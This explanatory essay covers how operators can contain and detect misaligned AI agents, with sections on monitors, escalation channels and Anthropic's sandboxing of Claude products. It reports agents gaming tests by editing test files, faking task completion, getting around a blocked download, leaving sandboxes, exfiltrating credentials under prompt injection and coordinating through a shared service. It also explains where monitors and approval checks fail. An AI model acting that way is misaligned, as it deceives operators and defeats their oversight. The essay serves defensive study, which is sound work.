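# Designing deployment environments that contain misaligned AI behaviour and bring it to light

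## Four aims: detecting, preventing, surfacing and contesting

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools that let it act as well as write, for example by sending an email, running a program or changing an entry in a database. The developer is the company that trains the model, and the operator is the organisation or person that puts it to work. The deployment environment is everything that determines what the agent can reach, which of its actions leave a record and whom it can contact. It includes passwords, log files, spending limits, backups and the colleague who answers the agent's questions.

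Suppose a furniture retailer gives an agent write access to its customer records and tells it to get the number of duplicate entries below a hundred by Friday. The agent clears the easy ones, but on Thursday evening 140 remain, including fathers and sons with the same name and couples who share an email address. It merges them anyway and reports the job done, and some customers lose their order history to a relative. This is misaligned behaviour, meaning an action by an AI system that goes against what its users, operators or developers intend, whatever the cause. The agent may have misread the records, or its training may have rewarded hitting targets by any means, but the harm to customers is the same in both cases.

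*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, defines misalignment in nearly the same way. It warns that the best-known cases of models lying, sabotaging tasks or blackmailing people come from staged experiments, which are "stress tests, not ordinary interactions". That distinction became harder to draw in 2026. In *Deviant Machines*, Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) analysed 18 incidents. In one, agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into production systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data and was not part of the test. Still, the two criminologists class only one of the 18 incidents as the work of a deployed agent, and they have low confidence that this agent acted on its own.

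### What each aim requires

An operator can respond to the risk of misaligned behaviour in four ways, which differ in when they apply, who carries them out and what happens if they fail.

Detection means inferring from outputs, logs or internal signals that an AI system is misbehaving or has misbehaved. It starts once the agent has left a trace, and if it fails, the operator goes on believing that nothing is wrong. The usual tool is a monitor, which can be a rule, a classifier, another AI model or a person that reviews the agent's actions. At the retailer, a rule that counts merges per hour would have flagged Thursday evening's activity. Somebody then has to read the flag and act on it, and this step can fail even when the monitor works. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that Hugging Face's security software combined the first signs of the intrusion into a coherent attack signal but did not rate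 the alert as critical, so the on-call team was not notified.

Prevention stops the agent from attempting a harmful action, or stops the action from taking effect. It is usually called containment when the environment does this by limiting what the agent can reach or change. The retailer could let the agent propose merges without carrying them out, cap the number per day, or confine the agent to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, with a copy of the records. Each measure shrinks the blast radius, the most damage the agent could do with the access it has. Whoever sets the permissions does the work in advance, perhaps weeks earlier, so nobody has to step in on Thursday evening. But if a limit has a gap, it won't stop harm done through that gap, and without a log there is no sign that the limit failed. Limits also get in the way of legitimate work every day.

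Surfacing means designing the deployment so that misbehaviour, or the conflict that leads to it, produces an early signal without anyone having to search for it. In the retailer's case, the conflict existed before any record was wrong, because the agent had a target it could not honestly meet. An escalation channel, a route (often a tool call) by which an agent can report a problem and hand it to a person, would have given the agent another option for the 140 entries. Unlike access limits, an escalation channel works only if the agent uses it and a person responds. If an agent never calls the tool, people cannot tell from that alone whether it had anything to report.

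Contestability is the practical ability of users, operators or affected outsiders to challenge what a system did and have it corrected. People usually contest an error after it has done damage, as when the son finds his father's sofa in his account. Even if everyone knows about the error, it can be corrected only if he knows whom to complain to and the retailer has a log that shows the merge, a backup from before it and an employee with the authority to restore the old entry.

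Lemieux and Abouzeid use a stricter test. They argue that a departure from the rules is reviewable only if it is authorised or within a stated scope, visible as it happens to the party entitled to object, open to being overruled at the time by an accountable human, and logged. They add that a visible departure can still be harmful. In every incident they studied, the developer or the evaluator judged what the agent had done, and nobody asked the affected outsiders. An operator can therefore be very good at correcting its own agents without giving anyone else a way to contest what those agents do.

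### Where the aims run together

A single device can serve more than one of the four aims. For example, a monitor that reads each database command before it runs and stops the bad ones both detects and prevents. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a similar tool called safeagents, which sits between an agent and its model, checks each tool call before the agent's software runs it, and blocks and logs the calls it finds unsafe. The same checks would detect unsafe calls but not prevent them if they were run only on a log of past calls.

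Timing and coverage therefore matter as much as accuracy. In a 2025 essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Joe Carlsmith calls the two problems oversight latency (the check comes too late) and oversight scarcity (checking everything takes too many resources). The usual answer to scarcity is to check a random sample, but this works less well when a scheme needs fewer bad actions. If a monitor reviews one action in ten, a scheme that needs 20 bad actions escapes all review with probability 0.9^20, or about 12%, while a scheme that needs only one, as deleting a database can, escapes with probability 90%.

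An escalation channel also serves two aims, prevention and surfacing. If the agent hands over the 140 awkward entries, the bad merges never happen, and the operator learns that the Friday target was a poor one. The channel changes what the agent can reasonably do next, whereas a warning about surveillance does not change its situation. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, tested both measures. They gave coding agents 20 small programming tasks, each with five tests, one of which contradicted the written specification, so no correct program could pass all five. An agent counted as cheating if it edited the test file or adapted its program to satisfy the faulty test.

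In half of the 600 planned runs, the instructions said that a human auditor would review every file change. Across five models, this notice lowered the odds of cheating (odds ratio 0.60), but the effect was not statistically significant after the correction that Ozer and Nti had preregistered. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 97% of runs without the notice and 75% with it, while the rates for the DeepSeek and Qwen models barely changed.

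Afterwards Ozer and Nti replaced the auditor with a short instruction. They told the models to put the specification first, leave the contradicting test failing and explain the conflict, and added that reporting it "is an acceptable outcome". No model cheated in any of the 280 runs. Eighty of those runs came from two Claude models that had never cheated, and the other 200 came from five models that had earlier cheated in 65% to 100% of their runs. That is a large change from so little text, but the analysis was exploratory. The instruction also combined a clear rule with permission to report, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. In addition, the researchers had planted the conflict and could describe it exactly, whereas the retailer did not know about the fathers and sons.

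### A worked example

The following example, with invented numbers, shows how the aims combine. An operator runs an agent 10,000 times, and without safeguards 50 of these runs would include a harmful attempt. With an escalation channel, the agent reports to a person instead in 30 of those runs, which leaves 20 attempts. Access limits stop 80% of these from taking effect, which leaves 4. A monitor reviews the actions that took effect and catches 90% of the harmful ones, or 3.6 on average. That leaves an average of 0.4 runs with undetected harm per 10,000, or one in every 25,000.

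The channel dealt with 30 attempts, the limits with 16 and the monitor with only 3.6, although the monitor has the highest success rate. The monitor catches those 3.6 after they have taken effect, so the operator knows about them but somebody still has to correct the records. Contestability affects how long the damage lasts, but it is not included in the count because it reduces neither the number of attempts nor the number that take effect. For the 0.4 that the monitor misses, a customer's complaint may be the only way anyone finds out.

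If the monitor also flags 1% of harmless runs, it raises about 100 false alarms. The reviewer then faces about 104 alarms, of which fewer than 4 are real, or about one in 29. People who open that many false alarms stop reading them closely. This is similar to approval fatigue, the loss of attention that sets in when people have to approve many actions. The earlier layers make the problem worse when they work well, because they leave fewer real attempts for the monitor to catch. If the monitor had faced all 50 attempts on its own, it would have caught 45, and nearly a third of its alarms would have been real.

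The calculation multiplies three failure rates: 50 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.4. This is valid only if each layer works as well on the attempts that reach it as it would on attempts in general, and there is no particular reason to expect that. A single gap in the agent's instructions could defeat all three layers. At the retailer, the instructions might not mention that two people can share a name. The agent would then file no report, because it would have no reason to doubt the merge. The database would accept the command, because merging is within the agent's permissions. If the monitor is a copy of the same model reading the same instructions, it would approve the merge as well.

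The table uses the same failure rates, taken over all 50 attempts, to compare two cases. In one, the failures are independent. In the other, they overlap completely, so every attempt the monitor would miss also gets past the limits and goes unreported by the agent.

| Layer | Share of attempts it fails to stop or catch | Attempts left, independent failures | Attempts left, overlapping failures |
|---|---|---|---|
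| No safeguards | – | 50 | 50 |
| Escalation channel | 40% | 20 | 20 |
| Access limits | 20% | 4 | 10 |
| Monitor | 10% | 0.4 | 5 |

Unnoticed harm rises more than twelvefold, from 0.4 to 5, although each layer would score the same as before if tested alone. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the extreme case. Ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten will all fail together once in ten billion times if they are independent, but one time in ten if they are perfectly correlated, in which case nine of them add nothing. Dung and Mai studied methods for training models and deliberately left out monitoring, but the same arithmetic applies to the layers of an environment. So does their advice that a mediocre safeguard that fails in a different way from the others can add more protection than a better one that fails when they do.

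Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, a 2025 essay on catching and correcting misaligned models, bases its whole strategy on this point. It proposes about half a dozen largely independent ways of detecting misalignment, none of them good enough to rely on alone. To test whether they are independent, a team that knows every safeguard would build a deliberately misaligned model and try to get it past all of them. This would measure how often the safeguards all fail together, which is the failure rate that matters and cannot be found by testing each one separately. The essay also concedes that the safeguards may not stay independent. Each time a developer catches a problem, adjusts the training and tests again with the same tools, the process selects somewhat for models that those tools cannot catch.

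### Insiders and situations

Organisations have always had to give dangerous access to people they could not fully vouch for. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, a June 2026 policy memorandum from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, proposes treating AI models in sensitive government work as insiders. The official American definition of insider risk suits AI systems well because it covers harm that someone with authorised access does "wittingly or unwittingly", so it requires no finding about intent. The memorandum recommends adversarial testing in the setting where the model will work, continuous monitoring, and control measures that still hold if a model gets past both. It also cautions that a model that misbehaves in an adversarial test will not necessarily do so once deployed.

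Insider-risk practice combines monitoring with other safeguards. For detection, the *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk*, a handbook of good practice for organisations, recommends establishing a baseline of normal behaviour so that unusual conduct stands out. It also recommends separation of duties, least privilege (giving each person only the access the job needs), controls on system changes, secure backups, and positive incentives that align the workforce with the organisation. Most of these measures would apply to an AI agent almost unchanged.

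The memorandum goes further and calls the risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from that of human personnel. This seems too strong. In *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, Shaw and Sellers trace how employees come to betray their organisations. The path runs from personal predispositions (drinking, trouble with rules) through stress (debt, bereavement, a bad review) to visible warning signs, which employers then ignore or mishandle. One dismissed chief information officer who later hacked his old company said he did it because security staff had humiliated him. The early stages depend on a personal life that an AI agent doesn't have. The last stage applies better to agents, since Shaw and Sellers find that a good response from the organisation can take a person off the path and a clumsy one can make matters worse. Official guidance has not caught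 up. Infosecurity Magazine reported that when the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency revised its insider-threat guide in September 2026, the new material on AI dealt with its use to manipulate or deceive and did not assess its role in insider incidents more broadly.

A second tradition pays less attention to the person. In the 1960s and 1970s, British government researchers studied young offenders in hostels and training schools, and found that whether a youth absconded or reoffended there seemed to depend more on how the institution was run than on his personality or background. *Situational Crime Prevention* (Clarke, 1997) describes the approach that grew out of such findings. It aims to prevent specific crimes, rather than detect and punish them, by changing the settings in which they occur so that they are harder, riskier, less rewarding or harder to excuse. Baggage screening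 nearly ended aircraft hijackings, and obscene phone calls seem to have fallen substantially when New Jersey introduced caller identification, without anyone having to reform the callers.

Lemieux and Abouzeid apply this framework to AI agents. It identifies three people who can stop an offence: a handler who restrains the offender, a guardian who protects the target and a place manager who runs the setting. For the retailer's agent, the handler is whoever writes its instructions and monitors it, the guardian is the database's own protection, and the place manager is whoever controls the sandbox and its connections. These roles transfer fairly easily because the underlying theory takes the supply of offenders as given and does not address motive. Theories that depend on frustration or social attachment transfer less easily. Lemieux and Abouzeid claim only that the incidents of 2026 fit the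 pattern the framework describes. That modest claim is appropriate because the record contains only cases that someone noticed and chose to disclose. *Guardrails Between Agents* similarly cautions that findings about people suggest which mechanisms to test on agents but do not predict the result.

Critics of Clarke's approach have long objected that a blocked offender will go elsewhere. Clarke answers that studies have generally found rather little of this displacement. The evidence for AI agents is thin and somewhat less reassuring. Lemieux and Abouzeid describe a case from training in which a web security service blocked an agent from downloading a public dataset from an Australian government agency. The agent probed the site for a weakness, then fetched the same file from a server the agency used for unreleased work. One case doesn't show how often agents do this, but it is a good reason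 to keep monitoring agents after blocking one route.

### Motives and options

Carlsmith gives a more general account of the choice between changing the agent and changing its surroundings. He is concerned with AI systems that seek power against human wishes, or "go rogue", which is a far graver problem than muddled customer records. He says an AI system goes rogue when its best rogue option is better by its own standards than its best non-rogue option. People can try to prevent this by changing the standards, which he calls motivation control, or by changing the options.

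Option control itself has two parts. The first restricts the rogue options. Carlsmith compares oversight to the guards in a prison and other hardening of the environment to the bars, so monitors count as guards and access limits as bars. The second improves the best cooperative option, which makes going along with people's wishes more attractive. An escalation channel can do this on a small scale. Before the retailer had one, the agent could either miss the target or fake it, and afterwards it could also escalate the problem. Contestability doesn't fit naturally into the scheme, which is about whether the AI system acts badly in the first place.

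One serious objection to relying heavily on option control is that it leaves the model's motives unchanged. On this view, a model that would do harm if it could might get the chance with each new tool or permission, so the lasting remedy is a better-aligned model. Carlsmith largely agrees about the most capable systems, which might use strategies that people could neither anticipate nor recognise in progress. He regards option control as most promising for earlier systems, and thinks a mature science of motivation control will be needed by the time anyone builds a superintelligence. CSIS wants lawmakers to require containment, but states that containment does not solve misalignment. Criminologists had the same argument decades ago. Clarke (1980), in *Situational crime prevention*, reports the prevailing opinion of the time that physical barriers merely suppress an impulse, which will come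 out on another occasion and perhaps in a more harmful form.

Ozer and Nti's experiment provides some good evidence for this side. Given the same tasks and tools, the two Claude models cheated in none of 240 runs and reported the faulty test in 238, so the environment had no cheating to contain.

It is hard to know in advance that one has such a model. When Ozer and Nti put written dilemmas to GPT-5.6 Sol, it declined the shortcut 200 times out of 200, but it cheated in 103 of its 120 coding runs. An operator who had relied on its written answers would have wrongly expected it not to cheat. Building better models also depends on somebody noticing what is wrong with the present ones. *Putting up Bumpers* says developers should treat the cause of misalignment "rather than simply masking the first symptoms", but its procedure begins when a test or monitor picks up a warning sign, sometimes after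 release. How developers use the warning sign also matters. Lemieux and Abouzeid cite an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which penalising a model for "bad thoughts" in its written reasoning produced models that hid their intent and went on misbehaving.

So the objection is probably right about the long run, and it is a good reason for developers to keep working on training. It is much less useful to operators, most of whom rent a model they cannot retrain. The retailer can switch to another supplier's model or change what its current agent can access, report and undo.

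## How Anthropic confines Claude in three products

An operator has to set access limits before an agent starts work, but one who buys a finished product gets most of those limits from the company that built it. Such companies rarely document their sandboxes thoroughly, as the programmer Simon Willison (2026) often complains on his weblog. He praised Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* as an exception. The May 2026 post explains how Anthropic confines its Claude models in three products and where the confinement failed.

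Anthropic divides the risk of running an agent into the chance of a failure and the damage a failure could do. Better training has lowered the chance of failure, but the possible damage keeps growing because people give agents more access. By May 2026, Anthropic routinely gave Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services, which it would have refused to do a year earlier.

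Harm can start with a careless or malicious user, with the model itself, or with an outsider who plants instructions in a file or web page that the agent reads (prompt injection). A password kept out of the sandbox cannot leak from it in any of these cases, so the operator doesn't need to predict which one will occur. Training and classifiers only change what an agent tends to do. Anthropic therefore advises setting the environment's limits first and treating the model's behaviour as a second layer of defence.

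The limits also have to change as models become more capable. Anthropic observes that such models make fewer obvious mistakes but are better at finding ways around the limits that nobody thought to block. Its staff have seen Claude leave a sandbox to help it finish a task.

### Three designs

Claude.ai is a chat service that also writes and runs code, in a container on Anthropic's servers. A container is a walled-off set of files and programs that normally shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with everything else on the machine. Anthropic uses gVisor, software that handles most of the container's requests to the kernel in the kernel's place, so the code inside has little direct contact with the kernel. Each session gets its own file system, which disappears when the session ends.

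Nothing runs on the user's computer, so Claude cannot reach the files or passwords stored there. It sees what the user uploads or links through a connector, which lets Claude read from or act in another service, such as an email account. The user needs no technical knowledge. Anthropic does not specify in the post which network traffic the container may send. Anthropic worried mainly about protecting its own servers and keeping customers' data apart, so most of the work before launch was ordinary network security. The design is safe partly because it limits Claude, which has no lasting workspace and cannot work on files on the user's computer.

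Claude Code, an agent for programmers, runs on the user's machine and can use its files, command line and network. At launch, it could read files freely but had to ask before changing a file, running a command or going online. This safeguard works only if the user can read a command and foresee its effect. Anthropic thought it was fair to expect this of programmers, who already install software from strangers several times a week.

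Anthropic later added a sandbox that users can switch on and the operating system enforces. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, Claude can change files only in the project's folder, and its network traffic goes through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that relays requests to approved domains and asks the user about new ones. The sandbox needs both limits because an agent with an open network could send out any secret file it can read, and an agent that can change any file could break out of the sandbox and get onto the network.

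This design is weakest at protecting credentials, which are often stored in files on the same machine. The sandbox allows reading by default, so the user has to block access to them. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt with instructions to send credentials to an outside server, and Claude sent them in 24 of 25 repeats. Anthropic's classifiers check whether an action matches what the user wants, and here the user had typed the instruction, so only a block on the outgoing traffic or on reading the folder that held the credentials would have stopped it.

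A version of Claude Code that runs in the cloud keeps important credentials outside the sandbox. Claude gets a limited credential that works only with a proxy. The proxy checks, for example, that Claude is sending code to the permitted branch of the project, and only then attaches the real credential. Willison describes a product from the software company Deno that protects any secret key in a similar way. Programs in the sandbox see a placeholder, which a proxy replaces with the key when a request goes to an approved host.

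Claude Cowork is for general office work. Someone in the furniture retailer's accounts department might use it to sort invoices, and this person can't be expected to judge whether a command that deletes files is safe. Anthropic decided that such users need a fixed boundary that doesn't depend on their approval, so it runs Claude's code in a virtual machine (VM), a simulated computer with its own kernel, file system and list of running programs. The VM can access only a settings folder and the folders that the user connects to it. Passwords stay in the computer's own password store. The VM receives a restricted token for each session, which can be revoked without affecting the user's own login. It can send network traffic only to an allowlist of approved hosts.

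In the first version of Cowork, the whole agent ran inside the VM, and no program outside could grant it an exception. But if the VM failed to start, Cowork stopped working. Anthropic then moved the agent's main loop, which decides what to do next, out of the VM but kept running code inside it. Anthropic considers the loss of security minimal because the VM still controls which files and network connections that code can access.

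This is probably right about code, but the VM now covers less of what Cowork does. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*, the file and web tools keep working when the VM is down, so something else must be limiting them. Anthropic says proxies enforce the file and network rules on tool calls. It also says its standard components, such as the VM software and gVisor, have proved dependable, while the parts it wrote itself, including a proxy, have failed.

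| | claude.ai | Claude Code | Claude Cowork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where code runs | Temporary container on Anthropic's servers | User's machine, in a sandbox if switched on | VM on the user's machine |
| What Claude can reach | Uploaded files and connectors | Most files to read, the project folder to change | Mounted folders and connectors |
| Where credentials sit | On the user's machine, out of reach | On the user's machine, often readable | In the computer's password store, with a restricted token in the VM |
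| Network traffic | Not specified in the post | Off by default in the sandbox, approved domains through a proxy | Hosts on an allowlist |
| Expertise the user needs | None | Reading shell commands | None for commands, some judgement about folders and connectors |

### How much approval prompts catch

Anthropic found that users of Claude Code approved about 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These rates don't prove that users were careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% concerned harmless commands. It is more informative to compare decisions within the same product, where users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes but only 3% of individual requests.

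To find out what people miss, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and did not tell them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no harmful effect. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop within a single session is consistent with approval fatigue.

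The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at stake, so a programmer guarding a real customer database might read more carefully. But even if ordinary users caught dangerous commands at three times the testers' rate of 13.6%, they would still miss most of them.

Anthropic has tried to solve the problem by having Claude ask for permission less often. In Anthropic's internal use, the Claude Code sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%, because Claude no longer had to ask about actions that stayed within the sandbox's limits. The figure measures interruptions, not safety, and it comes from Anthropic's staff, whose work may require fewer actions outside those limits than other people's. Users might also give each prompt more attention when there are fewer, but the study of testers did not examine this.

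Many users avoid the approval prompts, and a rule they switch off protects them less than a weaker one they leave on. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have turned off the checks at some point or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions begin with the checks off.

Anthropic's other answer is auto mode, in which a classifier replaces the human approver. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Claude can read files and edit those in the project without a check. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to the classifier, which first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, leaning towards blocking. If it flags an action, it reasons through the case before making a final decision. The classifier sees the user's messages and Claude's actions but not Claude's explanations, so Claude cannot persuade it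 to make a bad decision. After a block, the session continues and Claude looks for a safer route, but a person has to step in after three blocks in a row or 20 in total.

In the May post, Anthropic says auto mode catches about 83% of overeager actions, in which Claude tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. In one example, a user asks Claude to cancel "my job" on a shared computing cluster, and Claude picks the job with the most similar name, which may belong to somebody else. This is similar to the retailer's mistaken merges, so the 83% is the most relevant of Anthropic's figures to misaligned behaviour.

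The figure is also rather uncertain. It rests on only 52 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions, of which the classifier missed about nine, so the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 90%. All 52 came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the test leaves out actions that nobody noticed. The classifier wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Claude.

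In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but treated something the user had said as permission for it. A request to "clean up" a piece of work, for instance, does not clearly authorise overwriting its history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewriting the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

The classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers, far more than the testers did. It stopped 800 that testers had approved, while testers stopped only 6 that it had missed, so using both checks would have caught 943. If their errors were unrelated, testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. The two checks therefore tended to fail on the same commands, and the human check added even less than its low score would suggest.

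Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. This is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

Because of these results, Anthropic made auto mode the default on most plans in August 2026. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice is sensible, but the study of testers suggests it works only if reviews are rare enough that people read each change properly.

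### What an allowed address permits

A network allowlist restricts which hosts an agent can contact, but if it checks only the destination of a request, it doesn't restrict what the agent does there. Suppose the retailer allows a file-sharing site so that Claude can download invoice templates, and the site also accepts uploads to any user's account. Claude could then send the retailer's financial records to a stranger, unless something also checks the content of its requests.

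Anthropic made this mistake with its own address. Cowork can't work without contacting Anthropic's servers, so the allowlist let that traffic through. The same servers also offer file storage to every Anthropic customer, and an outside party reported that an attacker could use this to get files out of a user's workspace. Anthropic wrote that the data was exfiltrated even though the sandbox worked perfectly.

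Anthropic concluded that allowlisting a domain grants a capability, and that an attacker might use any function reachable through that domain. To fix this, it put a proxy inside the VM that passes requests to Anthropic only if they carry the token issued for that session. The check has to happen inside the VM because Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish Cowork requests from other customers' requests.

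The same reasoning applies to misaligned behaviour that no attacker caused. Anthropic describes an internal incident in which Claude, after an upload to an internal drive failed, tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt. A filter on destinations might well have allowed it, because programmers have ordinary reasons to use such a site. Least privilege for network access therefore has to limit what the agent may do at each address and whose account it may use there.

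### What isolation hides

Companies commonly install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on employees' computers. It records which programs run, which files they open and what they connect to, and raises an alarm if the pattern looks suspicious. When companies evaluated Cowork, their security teams asked why this software could not record what Claude was doing.

The cause was the VM, which runs programs on its own kernel and keeps its own process list. The EDR software therefore detects the VM as one large process and cannot monitor what happens inside it. By isolating Claude in the VM, Anthropic had improved containment but weakened detection. This was a serious loss for some customers, because their security rules require them to see what runs on every computer.

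Anthropic offered exported event logs as a partial substitute but conceded that they are not the same as live monitoring. *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise* says the events cover tool and connector calls, the files Claude read or changed, and whether each action was approved manually or automatically. A security team can reconstruct much of what happened from these logs. But Cowork produces the logs itself, whereas EDR software observes from outside, so if Cowork records an action incorrectly, the team has no independent record to check it against.

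An accurate log can also fail to reveal an attack. If text planted in a tool's output leads Claude to send data somewhere, the log will show a successful call that Claude had permission to make. Anthropic therefore prefers to inspect tool outputs before Claude reads them, though this slows the agent and does not catch everything.

Companies' visibility into Cowork has improved since May. Anthropic's June 2026 documentation stated that Cowork activity did not appear in audit logs or in the Compliance API, which companies use to retrieve records of their employees' use of Claude. Anthropic now includes Cowork in the Compliance API. EDR software still cannot look inside the VM. Cowork can now also run in the cloud, and EDR software cannot observe those sessions either, because they run outside the company's computers. A cloud session can reach a user's browser or local files only through the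 Claude desktop app while the app is online, and it can reach only files in folders that the user has connected.

A separate monitor inside the VM, for example, might recover more of the lost visibility, but it would be within reach of the agent it was watching. An outside monitor would need openings in the VM, and each one would have to be secured. If regulations require live monitoring, operators may have to keep Cowork away from the data those regulations cover.

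### Agents that share a service

All three designs put a boundary around one agent or one session. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, has raised the most serious doubt about this approach. His *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026) starts from the incidents that year in OpenAI's training and evaluation systems, in which agents in separate sandboxes used a shared software package service as a message board, where they divided up work.

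Those agents were allowed to reach the network only through the package service. In a passage Willison quotes, Green points out that the messages changed what the agents reading them did. He then asks what would happen if the service were email, Slack or a shared document, and the agents were different people's personal assistants. A message might take over one agent and get it to pass the same message to the next. Green compares this to a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another.

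The argument holds even if no sandbox fails in the usual sense. At the retailer, one agent might summarise customers' emails in a shared document, and another might read the document before it updates the customer records. Both agents stay within their permissions. But if the first agent writes that entries with the same address are safe to merge, the second may merge the records of fathers and sons who share an address. This can happen without anyone intending it, and neither agent's sandbox can prevent it, because the agents' jobs require them to share the document.

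After the February exercise, Anthropic staff posted the malicious prompt in Slack to discuss it, and someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. Staff then added a distinctive string of text to the thread so that they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt. Anthropic does not report that any agent did.

For now, the worm is a plausible extrapolation. The evidence that agents influence one another comes from training and evaluation, where many copies of similar models worked on similar tasks and had a reason to cooperate. Personal assistants with different owners and tasks may respond less readily to one another's messages. Green notes that OpenAI's alignment researchers have shown that models will pass on self-replicating instructions, but he knows of no case outside a test. The simpler claim, that isolating each agent does not isolate a group of agents with a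 shared place to write, seems well established.

The usual reply is that limits must cover the whole system. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, distinguishes between whether an agent can reach a resource and what it may do there. In its example, a gym agent's permissions specified which endpoint it could call but not whose reservation it could act on. CoSAI recommends tying each action to a particular person, resource and condition. When one agent delegates work to another, the second should never receive more authority than the first had.

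Docker's *17,600 Actions*, an August 2026 post, adds measures for shared services. It recommends that operators control who can write to places that outlast a single run, separate read and write permissions, and connect different agents' records so that patterns across them become visible. Docker sells container software and has a commercial interest in this area, but the advice fits the problem. For example, the retailer could let the email agent fill in fixed fields such as name, order number and complaint, and give it no free text box that the records agent reads.

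This reply is to accept Green's point and draw a wider boundary. It works best within one organisation, where somebody can list the agents and the places they share. The retailer cannot set the permissions of a supplier's agent that sends it emails. Rules on delegation prevent one agent from lending another authority it should not have, but they do not prevent the second agent from misusing its own authority. The records agent in the example already had permission to merge entries, so it would still be necessary to cap the number of merges, have a person approve unusual ones and provide a way to reverse them.

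### What newer models have changed

In May 2026 Anthropic advised other companies to rely on standard VM software because it had survived years of attack. By late August the security company Trail of Bits had concluded, from work with OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Cyber, that an off-the-shelf VM is no longer enough to contain an agent with strong hacking skills (quoted in Schneier 2026, *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*).

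The two positions are compatible because Anthropic was describing how its products had held up in use, while Trail of Bits was describing what a model with unusual skills in this area can do. An agent sorting invoices normally has no reason to attack its VM, but operators should no longer assume that a standard VM will contain a model whatever it tries. Trail of Bits points out that even seemingly harmless features, such as a display, give an agent more to exploit, so a VM with fewer features is safer. Sabin (2026), in *Forget the sandbox*, reports that the security industry as a whole is looking beyond traditional sandboxes. She quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who wants contained systems whose behaviour people can observe and whose limits they can test.

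Newer models are also harder to hijack. The testing company Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each for Anthropic, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Without auto mode's protections, the attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average. This makes Green's worm somewhat less likely, at least among agents running on these models. But Trajectory Labs developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and an attacker who adapts to the current one may do better. In May Anthropic reported that attacks on Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, but 5–6% of the time when the attacker had 100 attempts and could adjust.

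A researcher soon found a weakness in auto mode too. Willison reported in late August that Johann Rehberger, who specialises in such attacks, had got harmful code past Opus 5 in auto mode. Rehberger put his success rate at 80%. In a few runs Claude noticed the problem and tried to stop the program, but the classifier blocked it from doing so. Willison and Rehberger both conclude that unattended agents need a sandbox with restricted network access, and that operators should monitor the agents and keep credentials away from them.

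### What the operator has to decide

Anthropic chooses the kind of sandbox, but the operator decides how much to put inside it. In Cowork, the operator first chooses which folders to mount. Claude can damage any file it has permission to change in those folders, so an accounts department, for example, should mount only the folder of current invoices. Cowork can mount a folder as read-only, readable and writable, or writable without permission to delete. On company plans, an administrator can restrict which folders employees may mount.

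Connectors need more thought because they give Claude access to systems outside the VM. A connector that can only read a database is much safer than one that can change it. Tools that run on the user's own computer now operate outside the VM, and Anthropic leaves administrators to decide which to allow. A company can inspect such a tool and keep using the version it inspected, but the provider of a remote tool can change how it behaves after the company has approved it. Anthropic recommends testing any remote tool that isn't in Anthropic's directory on invented data first. Even a trustworthy connector can bring in untrustworthy text. An email connector, for example, fetches whatever people have sent.

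Somebody has to check what else the agent could do at each address on the network allowlist. The log collector, the server that receives Cowork's event records, does not have to be on the list. Anthropic sends the logs by a separate route that the list does not govern, although the company's firewall must let them through. This is useful because the agent does not need access to the place where the company keeps records of the agent's actions.

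According to Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*, Cowork exports no events until an administrator enters the collector's address. A retailer that installs Cowork and changes nothing will have no exported events, and its EDR software will not have monitored activity inside the VM either. Once the export is running, the company can combine it with the Compliance API, which attributes each session to an individual user. The events always include users' email addresses and the paths of connected folders, so the company also has to decide who may read them and how long to keep them.

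## How long it took to notice the test incidents of 2026

Access limits protect only against the routes somebody thought to close. The best argument for detection is that an activity log, such as the one Cowork can export, also records actions nobody expected. The furniture retailer could count merges per hour without predicting that its agent would merge fathers' records with their sons'.

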